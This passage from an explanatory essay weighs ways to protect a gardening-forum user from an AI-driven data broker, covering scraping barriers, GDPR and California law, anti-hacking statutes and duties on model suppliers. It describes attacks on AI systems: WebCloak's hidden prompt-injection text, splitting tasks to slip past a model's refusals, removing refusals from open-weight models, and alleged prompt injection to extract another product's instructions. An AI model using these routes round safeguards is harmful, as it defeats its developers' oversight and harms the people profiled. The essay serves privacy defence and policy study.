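A signal is much stronger when companies must follow it. AI developers that signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models committed to using crawlers that follow robots.txt when they collect training data. The code doesn't cover the broker, which isn't training such a model, but a similar duty on data brokers would.

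### Barriers that don't rely on obedience

A website can also make its pages harder for a machine to process. *WebCloak*, by Li, Qiu and colleagues, presents a way to do this in two layers. A typical page contains far more code than a model can take in at once, so scraping tools first cut it down with ordinary software that relies on standard labels, such as the one that marks an image. The first layer replaces those labels with random ones that change every session, and a small program in the visitor's browser restores the page so that people see nothing unusual. The second layer adds hidden text meant to mislead the model.

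On 27 of the most easily scraped pages, three leading tools found an average of 88.7 per cent of the images without WebCloak and none with it. Hardening could weaken WebCloak's second layer, which is a form of prompt injection, but should not affect the first in the same way, because scrambling doesn't ask the model for anything. Even when the researchers showed the tools how the scrambling worked, the first layer alone let through no more than 0.22 per cent of the images. Plain warnings on the same pages were much less effective, reducing the share of images found from 95 to 81 per cent for one tool and from 78 to 58 per cent for another.

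Li and colleagues designed WebCloak to stop novices and moderately skilled users. They accept that a determined expert could undo the protection on a single page by hand, though doing so across a whole site would take much more work. They tested it mainly on images, with only a small trial on text. Text is harder to protect because a broker can photograph anything another gardener can read on a screen and feed the photo to a model. Only the site's owner can install WebCloak, so Alice would have to ask the forum to do it. The forum would also have to check that the scrambled labels don't confuse the software that reads pages aloud.

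The forum could require people to log in, or limit how many posts an account can open in an hour. Either would slow the broker down, but the broker could open an account, and a login would also hide Alice's advice from strangers searching for help with their tomatoes. The forum could also use a service that blocks bots, but *OpenClaw Users Are Using Scrapling to Bypass Cloudflare and Other Anti-Bot Systems* reports that people who run the open-source agent OpenClaw have been pairing it with a free tool that gets past such services. More aggressive defences trap crawlers in endless junk pages, but United Nations University's *Beyond Robot.txt* warns that these can also trap the search engines that bring a site its visitors.

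### Legal rights

The law applies to the broker whichever model it runs, so hardening leaves legal rights intact. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Alice four that matter here:

- **Notice.** A company that gets her data from somewhere else must tell her, normally within a month, unless that would take disproportionate effort (Article 14).
- **Access.** She can ask for a copy of her file and for any available information about where the data came from (Article 15).
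- **Objection.** If the broker relies on its own "legitimate interests" to justify the profile, it must stop when she objects, unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. If the profile is for direct marketing, it must always stop (Article 21).
- **Automated decisions.** With some exceptions, a company may not make decisions about her by purely automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects (Article 22).

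Alice tried to do something close to what the right to object allows. Article 21 lets people who use online services object "by automated means using technical specifications". She could argue that a machine-readable objection attached to her posts counts. The broker could answer that no agreed specification exists for this, and that it can't match a forum nickname to a legal person. The first answer would no longer hold if a standards body or regulator adopted a signal for objections to profiling. The second seems implausible because the broker sells profiles of named individuals.

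Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the estimates are used. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. That ruling might cover Alice if a landlord turns her down because of the broker's estimate of her income. It probably wouldn't cover an estimate that only affects which advertisements she sees.

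Data protection authorities enforce these rights, and people can also go to court. The main difficulty is that Alice has to know the broker exists. In 2019, Poland's authority fined Bisnode for failing to notify roughly six million people whose details it had taken from public registers. A court later upheld the decision only in part. Of the roughly 90,000 people Bisnode did notify, more than 12,000 objected, which suggests that many people object once they find out.

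Data protection rights are also harder to enforce against distant companies. The Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, the American face search company, €30.5 million in 2024, and complained that earlier fines in other countries hadn't changed its conduct. These rights are more effective against the websites where information first appeared. Chen and colleagues helped some of their volunteers send erasure requests based on what the agent had found, and the publishers took down the original material and copies of it.

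In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, part of its Digital Omnibus package, that would strengthen some protections for data subjects and weaken others. They would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to use personal data to develop and run AI systems, but would give people an unconditional right to object to that use. They would also let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A stronger right to object would help Alice against brokers she can identify, but it wouldn't help her find them.

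California has tried to solve that problem. Under its Delete Act, a resident can send one request through a state website, and every registered data broker has to act on it, though the law depends on brokers registering. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026 and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. The law may not cover Alice's posts, because state privacy law largely exempts information people have made public themselves. But the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that an inference about someone can be personal information even if it comes from public sources. On that reading, the broker could keep her remark about the boiler but would have to delete its guess at her income.

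### Whether Alice's line is lawful

Using an exploit may also expose a person to legal risk, which an open notice or a formal objection hardly does. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo and colleagues argued that the main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, leaves unclear whether fooling a machine learning system counts as hacking. Congress passed the law in 1986 with break-ins in mind. Some harmful attacks could go unpunished if the law doesn't cover them, but if it does, it could frighten off researchers who look for bias and safety problems.

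Two parts of the Act matter for Alice. The first forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and it seems not to apply because the broker collects her post and she never enters its system. The second forbids knowingly sending information or a command that intentionally causes damage, which includes harm to the "integrity or availability" of data. A broker could argue that she meant to leave a gap in its records. Alice could answer that an estimate nobody made isn't damaged data, and that she only wrote on a forum she was entitled to use. Her answer seems stronger, but it would be weaker if she had planted a false income or, like the Brazilian artist, told the model to fill its output with nonsense. Britain's Computer Misuse Act may be riskier for that kind of sabotage, because it covers unauthorised acts meant to make data less reliable.

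Later cases have mostly narrowed the part of the Act about access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use a database doesn't break the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that collecting public web pages probably isn't unauthorised access. That decision helps the broker more than Alice, since it protects the scraping she objects to. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract the confidential instructions behind OpenEvidence's product. That case concerns an alleged attempt to take information by typing into another company's system, so we could learn little from it about a visible request on a forum. Courts don't appear to have ruled on a line like Alice's.

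### Duties on developers and operators

The developer supplying the model could also cut off the broker. Developers already forbid some uses in their terms and close accounts that break them, and Albert and colleagues proposed going further by refusing customers with poor human rights records. A broker can hide its purpose from a model that would otherwise refuse by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks, but the developer can see all the tasks on the account. The same sequence of requests repeated for thousands of forum members would make the purpose hard to mistake. However, the developer would have to monitor what its customers submit, which creates another privacy problem.

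Hussain describes how OpenAI, in February 2025, banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The tool was meant to find posts about human rights demonstrations and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI's investigators believed that the tool itself ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI could therefore take away the operators' programming help by banning the accounts, but it couldn't switch off the tool.

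Legislators can put duties directly on operators. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses, including some kinds of social scoring and building face recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping. The bans apply whether the model is rented or open-weight. But the Act doesn't ban guessing a gardener's income for an advertiser, and a broker that ignores the GDPR may well ignore another statute. A duty on suppliers has the advantage of falling on a few large companies that regulators can find.

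### The replacements compared

| Replacement | Who enforces it | Does hardening leave it intact? | Broker renting a closed model | Broker running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that refuses | Developer | Yes | Works sometimes, but the broker can split up the task | Fails once someone removes the refusals |
| Open notice | Operator or developer | Only if models still pay attention to it | Works if a person or rule acts on it | The broker can ignore it |
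| Preference signal | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires compliance | Yes | Depends on the broker's goodwill | Depends on the broker's goodwill |
| Technical barrier | Website owner | Yes, apart from hidden text | Slows down casual scraping | Slows down casual scraping |
| Legal rights | Regulators and courts | Yes | Work if Alice can find and reach the broker | Work if Alice can find and reach the broker |
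| Duties on suppliers | Developer or regulator | Yes | Work if the supplier looks for abuse | Fail, because there is no supplier |

An uncooperative broker with its own model can ignore most of the protections in this table. Barriers and legal rights still apply, because the broker has to get Alice's posts from somewhere and sell the profile to someone. They also reinforce each other. *hiQ* concerned pages that anyone could open, so a broker that breaks through a login is in a weaker legal position than one that copies a public page. The landlords and advertisers who buy profiles are often easier to find than the broker. A rule requiring them to check where a profile came from and whether the person had objected would make the profile less valuable, whichever model had produced it.

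Someone who builds a profile for private use has no buyers and doesn't appear on any register. A violent former partner can run an open-weight model at home, and the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activity, though laws against stalking and harassment may. That partner might use a few old posts to work out which town the victim has moved to, for less than the $3 per person that Chen and colleagues' agent cost. The victim can delete the posts and ask websites to remove copies, but someone may have archived them. None of the six replacements would reliably protect the victim. The exploit might not have either, since the protective injections that Chen and colleagues tried against their agent succeeded at most 0.23 per cent of the time.
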